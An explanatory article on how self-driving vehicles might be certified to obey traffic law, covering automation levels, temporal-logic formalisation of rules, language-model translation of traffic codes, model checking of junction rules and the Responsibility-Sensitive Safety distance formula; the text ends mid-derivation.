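# Certifying that self-driving vehicles obey traffic rules, and how they behave in situations nobody anticipated

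## What certifying a self-driving vehicle involves

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or lorry whose hardware and software do all the driving for at least part of a trip, including steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. Engineers call this hardware and software the automated driving system, or ADS. Because an ADS replaces the driver, it has to obey traffic law. Before a state allows an ADS on public roads, somebody has to decide whether to trust it to do so, and on what evidence.

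Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define three terms in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. A regulation is a rule, policy or law that a recognised authority issues to make systems safe in design and operation. A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to show that a system complies. For example, ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software. Certification is an independent body's determination that a system conforms to the regulations. Fisher and colleagues call this a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Even if a mathematician proves a theorem about a braking controller, the car is not certified until an authority accepts the theorem as evidence that a regulatory requirement is met, perhaps as part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably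 safe for a stated use).

### Why software cannot simply take the driving test

States already certify human drivers by licensing them. An examiner checks that the candidate knows the rules, then sits beside them for a short drive, which covers a tiny sample of what they will meet over the next fifty years. Examiners don't test whether a new driver will brake for a mattress in the road, and they don't need to, because an adult who can handle a busy roundabout almost certainly has the common sense to avoid a mattress and also wants to stay alive.

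Fisher and colleagues suggest deriving requirements from the human driving licence by listing what licensing assesses, working out how to assess the same things in software, and then listing everything that licensing takes for granted. Even the items on the first list have to be assessed differently. A written exam works on people because human memory is limited, so a candidate who answers the questions has probably understood some of the material, but a program can store the entire highway code without being able to apply any of it. The assessor therefore has to run scenarios in which the right behaviour depends on the rule being tested, or prove that certain properties always hold.

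The list of things taken for granted is harder, and most of Fisher and colleagues' examples come from flying. A pilot can recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before. A pilot will also notice if a wing comes off, so no regulation tells the operator to keep checking that both are attached. The designers of an autonomous aircraft would have to provide explicitly for the loss of a wing, as well as for the instability that follows. Rulebooks also leave out much of what an operator must never do, because every human operator already knows it. The comparison favours the software in some respects, and Fisher and colleagues see no need to examine it for aggression, impulsiveness or a big ego.

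A much longer driving test could not easily make up the difference. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) considers a requirement of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To check this statistically, a company would have to run unverified vehicles among the public for a long time. Fisher and colleagues stress that testing also has a more basic limit, because it can show that good behaviour occurs but never that bad behaviour is absent. And when the developer changes the software, the old test cases may no longer be adequate.

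An examiner can judge a driver from a small sample because examiners know a great deal about people in general. Nobody knows as much about a new piece of driving software, so formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of sampling, is attractive. *Perfecting self-driving cars*, a Robohub article by three computer scientists, explains the idea with school algebra, where one can prove that x + y equals y + x without trying every pair of numbers. A proof about an ADS would likewise cover every case, but only within the mathematical description of the vehicle and the road.

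### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

Leahy and colleagues define verification as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements. Validation checks whether those are the right requirements. A system can pass verification and still fail validation badly. Fisher and colleagues give the example of air traffic software required to keep the airspace free of conflicts, which it could do perfectly by grounding every aircraft. Similarly, a car that never leaves the garage breaks no traffic rules. Regulators who want a useful system have to specify how much traffic it must handle as well as what it must avoid.

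Software can be proved to meet its specification and still break the law. Suppose the specification lets an automated driving system exceed the speed limit when nothing else will prevent a crash. Engineers might verify the software against that specification without finding an error, but speeding in that situation would still be illegal under German law as Fisher and colleagues reported it in 2020. The law forbade drivers to exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations, on the argument that one may not endanger one person to save another.

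The same example shows why an assessor may need to know why a car acted as it did, as well as what it did. One car may speed because its map has the wrong limit, and another because its software has calculated that speeding will avoid a collision. A speed camera would record the same offence in both cases, but the first results from a data fault and the second from a design decision that somebody must be prepared to defend.

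Leahy and colleagues point out that for many complex systems, engineers can only verify a model, a simplified description that keeps the features relevant to the requirements. What they prove about the model may not hold on the road if the model leaves out something that matters.

### Who has to act on a motorway

How much an authority must establish about the software depends on how much of the driving a human still does. The usual scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while a human supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the entire driving task while engaged, and only these systems count as an automated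 driving system (ADS). At Level 3 a human must respond when the system signals for help. At Level 4 the system needs no human within set limits, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. The 2021 text is still the reference edition, though the catalogue entry for its international equivalent, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), marks it as due for revision.

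The differences are easiest to see on a single trip. Someone joins a motorway, switches the system on and heads for a town an hour away. On the way, a radar sensor might fail, a tyre might burst, or a crash ahead might block the lanes.

With a Level 2 system, the human driver is responsible for all three problems. The system can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to keep watching and take over immediately when needed, even without a warning. SAE International assigns roles according to how the manufacturer designed the system, regardless of what the person in the seat is doing, so a driver who has been reading messages is still the driver.

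With a Level 3 system, the human may stop supervising but must remain ready to take over, a role called the fallback user. If the radar fails, the ADS issues a transition demand, which is a request that the human take over, and continues driving at reduced speed for several seconds while the human gets ready. It issues the same demand when it reaches a crash scene it cannot negotiate. If a tyre bursts, SAE International expects the fallback user to feel the car pulling to one side and to act even without a demand. A user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback user, and the vehicle may end up making a controlled stop in its own lane. Some Level 3 systems can pull onto a clear hard shoulder on their own, but the definition of the level does not guarantee this.

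At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. The ADS has to cope with the radar, the tyre and the crash scene, or else bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the chance of a collision. A motorway system may have to leave the live lanes before stopping. When the motorway ends, the system alerts the passenger that it is time to drive and stops the vehicle safely if nobody responds.

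"Within set limits" refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the manufacturer has designed the system to work. The ODD for this trip might be motorways in fair weather with visible lane markings. A system can sometimes keep driving when one of these conditions briefly fails. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 3 system whose ODD requires visible lane lines uses its map and the vehicle ahead to cross a short stretch where the lines have faded, and prompts the human to take over only when the lines disappear for longer.

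A narrow ODD makes certification much easier because the assessor can drop every requirement for conditions outside it. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on enclosed tracks where almost nothing can get in the way. But an ODD specifies only operating conditions, so unexpected events can still happen within it. SAE International gives the example of a driverless vehicle that encounters unannounced roadworks within its ODD and cannot proceed until a person at a remote site gives it a path around them.

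The manufacturer assigns a vehicle's automation level, and SAE International states that no practical set of tests could conclusively confirm it. The scale also sets no performance requirements, so a high level does not certify the vehicle or show that it drives well. An authority that receives an application for a "Level 4" vehicle knows from the level who is supposed to act when something goes wrong, but not how well the system will do so.

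### Reactions, rules and principles

The levels divide the work between human and machine. Fisher and colleagues divide the machine's share into three layers, according to the kind of decision involved.

The reactions layer makes fast, continuous adjustments, such as steering to stay in lane or braking to hold a gap. An aircraft's autopilot does this sort of work. Above the reactions layer, the rules layer explicitly describes the required behaviour, which traffic law sets for a car. The principles layer is for situations that no rule covers, or in which following the rules is impossible or wrong. It supplies general principles, with priorities among them, from which the system has to work out how to behave. The human counterpart in aviation is airmanship, the seasoned judgement of a good pilot. The layers classify decisions, and a developer need not build the software in three matching parts.

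A robot vacuum cleaner does not need the top layer, because one simple rule covers every emergency it is likely to have: if it jams, overheats or gets stuck, it switches off. A car at motorway speed has no equally harmless way to stop operating.

The principles layer handles two different problems. In the first, the vehicle has good reason to break a rule, as when an obstacle fills the lane and the only way past is on the wrong side of the road. In the second, no rule applies. The distinction matters for proof because an engineer can list exceptions to a known rule in advance but cannot list situations that nobody thought of.

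In 2020 Fisher and colleagues placed the "driverless" cars of the day almost entirely in the reactions layer. The software followed lanes and controlled speed, and the human looked after traffic law and anything unexpected. Vehicles driving in convoy would need a rules layer as well, with a human still responsible for surprises. Only full automation would need all three. (Driverless taxis have gone into commercial service since, so that picture of the vehicles has aged.)

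They regarded existing verification techniques and regulations as sufficient for the reactions and rules layers of a self-driving car. For the principles layer, they noted that the requirements did not exist yet and offered a few candidates: avoid harm to humans where possible; if a problem occurs, move safely to an approved parking area; slow down when the perceived risk of collision is high or confidence in the sensors is low. These are sensible, but nobody could verify software against them without first defining how much risk is high and what counts as possible. Elsewhere in the paper, they cited early work on an unmanned aircraft that ranks bad outcomes and picks the least bad, with a proof that it follows the ranking, but they presented it as an initial attempt.

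The confident half of that verdict is a judgement from 2020, and it fits a little awkwardly with the rest of its paper. Fisher and colleagues also write there that neither the industry nor regulators could yet certify self-driving cars as reliable or safe. They describe standards as natural-language texts that need human interpretation, and say that no existing tool can turn them into clean formal specifications. Probably the fairest reading is that the techniques were good enough once somebody had done the considerable work of writing the rules down precisely, for instance in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually hold.

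Four years later, Leahy and colleagues, including Fisher, sounded more cautious. In their example, a vehicle that sees a pedestrian must stop at least ten feet away. This one rule requires the system to detect the pedestrian from sensor signals, decide to stop, and brake, and engineers describe each of those steps in different terms. Verifying any one step may be feasible, but they consider combining the results into a claim about the whole vehicle an unsolved problem. If they are right, evidence that is sufficient for each of the two lower layers separately may not be enough for a car that needs both at once.

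An authority therefore faces three questions. Can anyone prove that an ADS follows traffic law, given that legislators wrote the law for people? If so, what does the proof leave out, given that it holds only for the situations it describes? And can a human handle the situations it leaves out? Level 3 depends on a human being able to do so, but Fisher and colleagues list as one limit of human operators that nobody can take control of a system instantly, because a person first needs time to work out what is going on.

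## Turning traffic law into rules a machine can check

Nobody can prove that software obeys an instruction like "keep a sufficient distance", because a proof needs a statement that is definitely true or false of any given drive. Traffic law is full of such instructions, partly because courts often have to decide cases on thin evidence and loose wording lets them do so (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020, *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*). A self-driving car records the traffic around it, so an authority could hold it to a much more exact rule if somebody wrote one.

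Maierhofer and colleagues wrote a set of machine-checkable traffic rules for German motorways. For each rule, they collected the relevant legal texts and restated them in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check the result. They then defined each term so that a computer can work it out from positions, speeds and a map, and combined the terms into a logical formula. Finally, they tested the formulas on recordings of real traffic. Nearly every step involves choices that the law does not settle.

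### Choosing the text and defining the terms

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic codes, is too general to yield detailed rules. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore also used the German traffic code, court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers.

Britain's Highway Code mixes legal requirements, marked "must", with recommendations, marked "should". *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) converts the code's 307 rules by hand into 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language built around facts and if-then statements. It drops rules that make no sense for a self-driving car, such as the one about tinted glasses in poor visibility, and splits others into parts. The car sends the resulting program, RoTRA, a description of the road situation and its intended manoeuvre, and RoTRA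 returns a list of recommended actions, each labelled "must" or "should". If a car has left a patch of fog with its fog lamps still on, the list includes switching them off, labelled "must".

The labels affect how a car drives. Collenette and colleagues simulated two cars, one that followed everything on RoTRA's list and a "morally bankrupt" one that followed only the "must" items. The second car obeyed traffic lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower vehicle, and it turned right in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers considered its driving technically legal but would have failed it on a driving test. An authority that formalised only the specific legal duties would have no grounds to fail it.

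Once the drafters have chosen the text, they need a measurable definition of every term. Logicians call this a predicate, a property that is either true or false at each moment. Some are easy: a vehicle is at a standstill if its speed is within a small measurement error of zero. "Sufficient distance" is harder. The Vienna Convention tells a following driver to leave enough room to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops, but gives no figure. Rizaldi (2019), in the thesis *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, criticises earlier work for simply assuming five metres, which nothing guarantees to be safe. Engineers can calculate the distance instead:

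`safe distance = v²/2b − u²/2c + v·t`

Here v is the car's speed, b its hardest braking and t its reaction time, while u and c are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle in front. The first term is the car's braking distance. The formula subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle in front and adds the distance the car travels before its brakes respond. To define a "sufficient" gap, Maierhofer and colleagues set b at 10 m/s², c at 10.5 m/s² and t at 0.3 seconds. No legislator chose these values. If both vehicles are doing 108 km/h, the required gap is only about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, it would be about 32 metres.

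In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) separate the logic of a rule from the meaning of its terms. They first write the rule with undefined placeholders, then define them in Isabelle, a theorem prover that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Isabelle can then generate the code that checks a drive against the rule. Rizaldi's thesis also proves that its safe-distance expression is sound. It bounds the rounding errors of computer arithmetic so that they cannot make an unsafe gap look safe.

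This is about as rigorous as formalisation gets, and it takes a lot of work. Before Rizaldi could define "overtaking", he had to describe lanes geometrically and have a verified way to tell which lane a car occupies. According to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), the overtaking work covered three German rules.

### Always, eventually and until

Many traffic rules concern a sequence of events, so they need a logic that can express time. Temporal logic adds operators for this, and the basic ones are "always" (written G, for globally), "eventually" (F, for future) and "until" (U). Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023) give an example in their review *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, which looks like this with the abbreviations spelled out:

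`G( pedestrian on road → ( slow down U pedestrian on pavement ) )`

The arrow means "if … then". At every moment, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement.

The example is in linear temporal logic, in which only the order of events counts, so a car that takes an hour to stop still satisfies the rule "eventually stop". Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so `F[0,5] stop` means that the car stops within five seconds. It also has operators for the past, such as "once" (O), which is true if something held at some earlier moment. Signal temporal logic compares measured quantities, such as speed and the speed limit at each instant, and can also give a score for how narrowly the car kept the rule. Mehdipour and colleagues found that signal temporal logic was the preferred logic for road rules in the work they reviewed.

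### Stopping for a school bus

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, a rule that Waymo's driverless taxis have broken in service. A simplified version, which is not the statute of any particular state, goes as follows. If a school bus ahead has stopped with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, stop short of it and stay there until both signals end. A direct translation is:

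`G( ( bus ∧ (lights ∨ arm) ) → ( halted U (¬lights ∧ ¬arm) ) )`

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The variable "bus" is true when a stopped school bus is ahead, and "halted" is true when the car is stationary short of it.

The formula has several faults. A car travelling at 50 km/h when the lights begin to flash violates it immediately because the car has not already stopped, and so does every other moving car in front of the bus. The rule has to allow time to stop and provide for a car that is already too close to stop in time.

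Yellow traffic lights raise the same problem. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) requires a car to stop at yellow only if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². The bus rule could include the same condition, but the choice of braking limit would matter a great deal. Ignoring reaction time, a car at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop at 4 m/s² and about 12 metres at 8 m/s². If the car is 18 metres from the stopping point when the bus's lights come on, it must stop under the 8 m/s² limit, but under the 4 m/s² limit it may drive past, even though there may be children in the road.

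Flashing lights cause another problem because they are dark part of the time. If "lights" means "lit at this moment", the rule lets a car stopped for a bus without a stop arm drive on at the first dark interval. The backward-looking operator solves this if "lights" is defined as `O[0,1] lit`, which means lit at some point in the last second.

"Until" has a catch as well, because it requires the awaited event to happen. If the bus breaks down with its arm out, or the recording ends while everyone is still waiting, the formula counts the patient car as a violator. Logicians have a weaker "until", written W, that allows the waiting to go on indefinitely. A repaired version might be:

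`G( ( bus ∧ (lights ∨ arm) ∧ can_stop ∧ ¬divided ) → ( (short W off) ∧ F[0,10](halted W off) ) )`

"Off" means both signals have ended, and "short" means the car has not reached the bus. Under this rule, whenever a signalling bus is ahead on an undivided road and the car is able to stop, the car must stay short of the bus until the signals are off. It must also stop within ten seconds and remain stopped until they are off.

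Several of these terms still need decisions that the plain sentence leaves open:

- **Distance.** The ten-second limit makes sense only if "bus" means a bus within, say, 50 metres. Otherwise the car would have to halt far down the road. Somebody also has to decide how much room to leave in front of the bus.
- **Divided roads.** A state may exempt traffic on the far side of a divided road. The drafter then has to decide whether a painted strip, a turning lane or a low kerb divides it.
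- **Failed lamps.** The "or" covers a bus whose lamps have failed but whose arm is out. If both have failed, the formula imposes no duty to stop, even with children crossing. If the arm has jammed in the out position, the car has to wait behind an empty bus even when its driver waves the traffic past.

Whoever writes the formula has to sort this out in advance for every bus, whereas a police officer could sort out most of it on the spot.

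### Testing the formulas on human drivers

Recorded traffic offers one check on such choices. Maierhofer and colleagues presented nine motorway rules in 2020 and tested eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways that followed each vehicle for several seconds. About 63% of the vehicles kept a safe distance and 78% kept to the speed limit. Only 37% obeyed all eight rules. (The ninth, about making room for merging traffic, did not apply because the recordings contained no access ramps.)

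The result for safe distance is striking because the reaction time is only 0.3 seconds, and a longer one would have produced more violations. The perfect scores for the rules on stopping, reversing and leaving an emergency lane show only that the formulas raised no false alarms, because those situations never came up in the recordings.

The 2022 paper by Maierhofer and colleagues covers five rules for intersections: stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority signs and left turns. About 90% of the recorded vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, which the paper describes as low, since most of them never passed a stop sign. It attributes the violations to drivers who rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line. For traffic lights, 18% of vehicles broke the rule, but they were simulated, so the figure is not evidence of how people drive.

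The stop-sign formula is also stricter than the text of the sign, which, as the paper translates it, only requires the driver to stop and give way. The formula requires a standstill of three seconds within one metre of the line, so a driver who stops completely for two seconds, or who stops a metre and a half back, fails.

When many people violate a formula, either they are breaking the law or the formula is stricter than the law, and we can't tell which from the recording alone. With speeding, they are probably breaking the law. Stop sign violations may well be a mixture of the two, and someone with legal knowledge would have to go through the cases.

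Even this set of intersection rules leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles and signals from police officers, and it assumes that nothing blocks the car's view. According to the paper, self-driving vehicles probably cannot be certified to drive among human drivers without such rules. That seems fair, but an authority would need many more of them.

### Exceptions and vague words

Drivers on German motorways may not drive faster than the traffic in the lanes to their left, with some exceptions. For example, they may do so if the traffic on the left is in a queue and they go only slightly faster. Maierhofer and colleagues had to define a queue (at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 60 km/h or less) and "slightly faster" (by less than 20 km/h), and then write each exception into the formula. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and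 Knoll, 2020) puts exceptions in the "if" part of a rule. Either approach works, but the formulas get long, and every new exception means rewriting a formula and checking it again.

Defeasible logic is meant for this difficulty. A general rule supports its conclusion only provisionally, and a listed exception can defeat it, whereas in ordinary logic a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. The drafter could leave the rule "stop for a signalling school bus" unchanged, add a separate rule that traffic on the far side of a divided road need not stop, and state that the second rule prevails. Statutes are often laid out the same way, as general rules with separate exceptions.

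Collenette and colleagues describe a project by Bhuiyan and others that applied this approach to the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. The project combined defeasible logic with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and had experts assess the results in simulated overtaking scenarios. The method handles only exceptions that someone has listed. It also needs the rules to be ranked by priority, which causes problems when two serious duties conflict.

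Unlike exceptions, which are at least specific, words such as "reasonable" or "with due care" are what lawyers call open-textured. Nobody has settled in advance which cases they cover, so courts decide as cases arise. RoTRA encodes such words directly. When the car with the forgotten fog lamps queries it, the advice also includes the duties to be considerate to others and to drive with care and attention. These state the law correctly, but they don't help a car decide what to do. Collenette and colleagues consider a definition of "considerate" beyond the scope of their paper, but suggest that following the "should" advice may partly substitute for one, since the morally bankrupt car went wrong by ignoring that advice.

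RoTRA also takes the answers to some hard questions as input. The Highway Code requires headlights when visibility is "seriously reduced", which it explains as "generally" less than 100 metres. In RoTRA, "visibility seriously reduced" is a fact that the car supplies, so the manufacturer ends up deciding what the phrase means.

The intersection rules, by contrast, define "endanger" with numbers. A car that enters the crossing ahead of another vehicle does not endanger it if the other vehicle does not arrive at the shared area within one second and the first car does not cause it to brake at 1 m/s² or more from within 15 metres. A separate waiting time of half a second applies when the other vehicle goes first. With these numbers, a computer can check the rule, and an engineer can try to prove that the software follows it. The drawback is that a gap of 1.1 seconds passes on ice as well as on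 dry tarmac, whereas a court could treat the two differently.

### Having a language model do the translation

Formalising rules by hand is slow, and the work must be repeated for each country and after each change in the law, so several groups have tried using large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) compiled 50 traffic rules from the German code, the Vienna Convention and earlier research, together with correct formulas in metric temporal logic. GPT-4 translated 73% of the rules correctly when the examples in its instructions were worked out step by step, and 44% when they showed only the finished formulas.

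All of GPT-4's formulas in the step-by-step test were grammatical, so a syntax checker would have accepted every one. The most common errors were in the logical connectives, such as "and", "or" and "if … then". For example, one test rule begins "At roundabouts and crossroads". The "and" has to become "or" in logic, because no car is at both at once. Only the GPT models got this right. Manas and colleagues intend the system to draft formulas that a person then corrects.

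Two years later the results were not much better. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. Their method has the model identify who must do what, describe the whole road scene in words, and then write the Prolog rule. The scene description matters because the legal text leaves so much unstated. A ban on using the oncoming lane to overtake, for example, presupposes that the white line separates opposing traffic. With this method the model got 15 of the 20 rules right, compared with 12 from the plain text with worked examples and 11 when the input was a more regimented form of English.

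Twenty rules about one road marking are a small sample. Current models may well do better than GPT-4.1, which was no longer a leading model in 2026. Still, an error rate of one in four is far too high to use the output without review. At that rate, a code of 307 rules would contain more than 70 mistakes.

Finding the right law for a situation is also difficult. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a small language model which types of road situation each one applied to. Without special training, the model found about 96% of the correct situations, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. For instance, it often matched provisions that merely mentioned traffic lights to crossroads. After Jian and colleagues trained a short set of cues for each type of situation, 76% of the proposed matches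 were correct, and the model still found 95% of the right ones.

They also had their system write out the resulting duties and prohibitions, and reported large gains in accuracy there too. However, they scored these texts by how closely the wording and meaning resembled human-written answers, and such a score may hardly change if a sentence loses the word "not".

Small words such as "unless", which traffic law uses often, also cause errors in other fields. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a paper on aerospace software, describes a requirement in which GPT-4o turned "unless" into a simple negation when it meant "until a condition occurs". In another error, GPT-4o left out an "if … then", and its later attempts built on the mistake.

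### Whose formula counts

The German and British formalisations are research projects with no legal force, although lawyers helped with the German rules, which makes them more credible. Governments have taken some steps towards official versions. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that the US Federal Highway Administration began work in 2021 on a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles. Collenette and colleagues think governments will have to lead the certification process and pass the laws behind it.

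A formula could gain authority if a legislature enacted it alongside the ordinary text, a transport ministry published it as an official interpretation, or an approval authority accepted it for its own decisions. Enactment would give it the most weight, but the legislature would have to choose the formula's reaction times and distances and say whether the formula or the text prevails when they disagree. Under the other two options, a judge could still read the statute differently after a crash and find that a car that complied with the formula had broken the law.

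Whoever approves the formula has to compare it with the law, because no later step in the process will do so. Collenette and colleagues note that a car proved to follow RoTRA's directives is guaranteed to follow the rules of the road only if RoTRA represents those rules correctly. An example from the test set for *TR2MTL* shows how a formula can depart from the law. The German code says that drivers may go only as fast as they can while keeping constant control of the vehicle. To make such phrases concrete, Manas and colleagues replaced them with conditions such as a speed below the maximum limit. That may be acceptable in a translation exercise, but on an icy road a car can be within the limit and still be going too fast for anyone to control. An engineer could prove that the car always satisfies the formula, and an onboard monitor would report no violation even if the car slid off the road.

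## Proving before deployment that the software follows the rules

After an authority accepts a formula for a traffic rule, the manufacturer still has to show that its software obeys it, preferably before the car drives near the public. To prove this, engineers need a model of the vehicle, covering what the software can decide and how the car moves as a result, and a model of the surroundings, covering what other road users might do. The property they have to prove is the formula.

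A proof covers only the situations that its models allow. If the engineers assumed that the car can always brake at 8 m/s², the proof does not apply to a car with worn brakes that can brake at only 5 m/s².

Engineers mostly use one of two techniques. In model checking, a program searches every state reachable from the model's initial state for one that violates the property. If it finds one, it prints the steps that led there. An engineer can replay this counterexample to see what went wrong. The search is automatic, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of road users. Ten road users, each at one of 100 positions and one of 10 speeds, can be arranged in 10³⁰ ways.

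Theorem proving avoids the search. A person derives the property from the assumptions, and a program checks each step. A single proof can cover infinitely many speeds and distances, which suits the continuous motion of a car. But an expert has to find the proof, and when an attempt fails, it may be unclear whether the property is false or the expert has missed a valid proof.

Model checking is far more popular than theorem proving. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024. Of these, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving, with some using both.

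### Three rules at a junction

The British Highway Code has 14 rules for road junctions. *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) covers the first three. Under rule 170, drivers should watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap. They must stop behind the line at a stop sign (rule 171) and give way to traffic on the main road at broken white lines (rule 172).

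To represent a car facing these rules, Alves and colleagues built a timed model of the car and the junction, and a working program, called an agent, that makes the car's decisions. They checked the two with different tools.

The timed model consists of five small machines representing the car, the junction, the traffic sign, the road users and the gap in the traffic. Each machine moves between a handful of states, such as "waiting" or "checking for a safe gap", and a clock limits how long the car spends in some of them. A model checker called UPPAAL confirmed 18 properties of this model. One is that the car never enters the junction while a road user is crossing. Another is that a car with permission to enter eventually does, which rules out a car that obeys the law by waiting forever. Each check took at most a hundredth of a second.

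The agent stores goals and beliefs about the world, and has plans for what to do when a new one appears. For instance, if it comes to believe that the junction is free, it checks for a safe gap. It has separate plans for stop signs and give-way signs, so an investigator can later trace which rule it was following. Alves and colleagues ran the agent in a simulated junction where signs, road users and gaps appear at random, and used a second model checker, AJPF, to verify 12 more properties. One is that whenever the agent enters the junction, it believes that there is a safe gap and that nobody is in the square it was watching.

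AJPF found 703 distinct states in this search and took six to ten seconds per property. That is a very small number of states for a traffic scene, because the researchers left so much out. The simulated junction has nine squares, the car has no speed or trajectory, and the model omits collision avoidance. The agent adds the belief "stopped" as soon as it perceives a stop sign, but nothing in the simulation brakes.

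The proof covers the order of the car's decisions, given its beliefs. If a camera misses a cyclist, the agent will believe the junction is free and drive in, and all 12 properties will still hold. I expect most of the danger at a real junction to come from errors in forming those beliefs from sensor data.

The Highway Code doesn't specify how long a driver should watch or wait, so Alves and colleagues chose the model's time limits themselves, such as one to five time units for waiting. Several of the UPPAAL properties state that the car's clock stays within these limits. Alves and colleagues conclude that the limits are reasonable and could go into a digital highway code. That conclusion is too strong, because the check shows only that the car obeys the limits in its own model, and five units could still be an unreasonable time to wait.

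Their formula for rule 172 also seems to contain an error. It is meant to require the car to give way when it enters a junction with a give-way sign. The printed formula has "and" in place of "when", so read literally it requires the car to be entering the junction at every moment. This did not affect the 30 properties that the tools checked, because those are separate statements.

Extending the work to a realistic junction would be hard. Alves and colleagues warn that model checking scales poorly as the grid grows, although going from one road user to three took UPPAAL almost no extra computation, because each road user in the model is either crossing or away. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) later wrote all the junction rules, 170 to 183, as logic rules that a simulated car can query. This makes more of the Highway Code machine-readable, but proving that a car follows the rules would be a further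 step.

### Motorways as a grid

A grid is less of a handicap on a motorway, where much of the planning concerns which lane to use and which vehicle to follow. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, designed a logic for this kind of planning. It adds directions and names to the usual operators for time. A formula can jump to the cell that a named vehicle occupies, written @, and then look at the neighbouring cells:

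`G( @A Front B )`

An engineer can write a formula which means that at every moment, the cell in front of vehicle A contains vehicle B, as in a convoy. Another operator stores a vehicle's current position under a new name so that the formula can refer to it later. The engineer can then express that a car is parked by requiring its position at every later moment to equal the stored one.

The names also make the search shorter. If a formula always places B one cell ahead of A, the model checker does not have to try any other position for B. Tulcan and colleagues wrote a basic checking algorithm and two that use such shortcuts, and tested them on scenarios including following, overtaking and driving in convoy. They report an exponential improvement in speed. They recommend the algorithms for work done in advance, such as generating test cases, and see the logic as a link between high-level planning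 and the software that controls the car's exact motion.

A grid model leaves out what happens between steps. "A and B never collide" could be written as `G( @A ¬B )`, which means they never occupy the same cell. But if two cars in neighbouring cells swap places in a single step, they satisfy the formula even though they have driven through each other. The engineer has to forbid such moves separately, or use a model in which cars move continuously.

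### Deriving a safe following distance

The best-known rule for continuous motion is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, from the technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes a crash. They don't aim for one that never crashes, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from driving into it.

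RSS bases its definition of "causes" on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It makes this vague principle precise by setting definite assumptions about how badly other road users might behave, and defines careful driving under those assumptions. The simplest of its common-sense rules is not to hit the car in front. Others include not cutting in recklessly and taking care where the view is limited.

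For that rule, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume the worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes time to respond and may accelerate until it does. It then brakes, but more gently than the front car. The safe distance is the smallest gap that still prevents a collision.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. The rear car has a response time ρ of 0.5 seconds and might accelerate at a = 3 m/s² during it. Afterwards it brakes at b_min = 4 m/s² or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max = 8 m/s². The calculation goes as follows:

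- **Before the rear car brakes.** It covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², where v_r is its initial speed. This is 15 metres plus about 0.4 metres for the acceleration.
- **While the rear car brakes.** Its speed has risen to v_r + ρ·a, or 31.5 m/s. Its braking distance, v²/2b as before, is 31.5²/8, or about 124 metres.
- **While the front car brakes.** From its speed v_f, the same formula gives 30²/16, or about 56 metres.

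The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' total distances:

`d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)`

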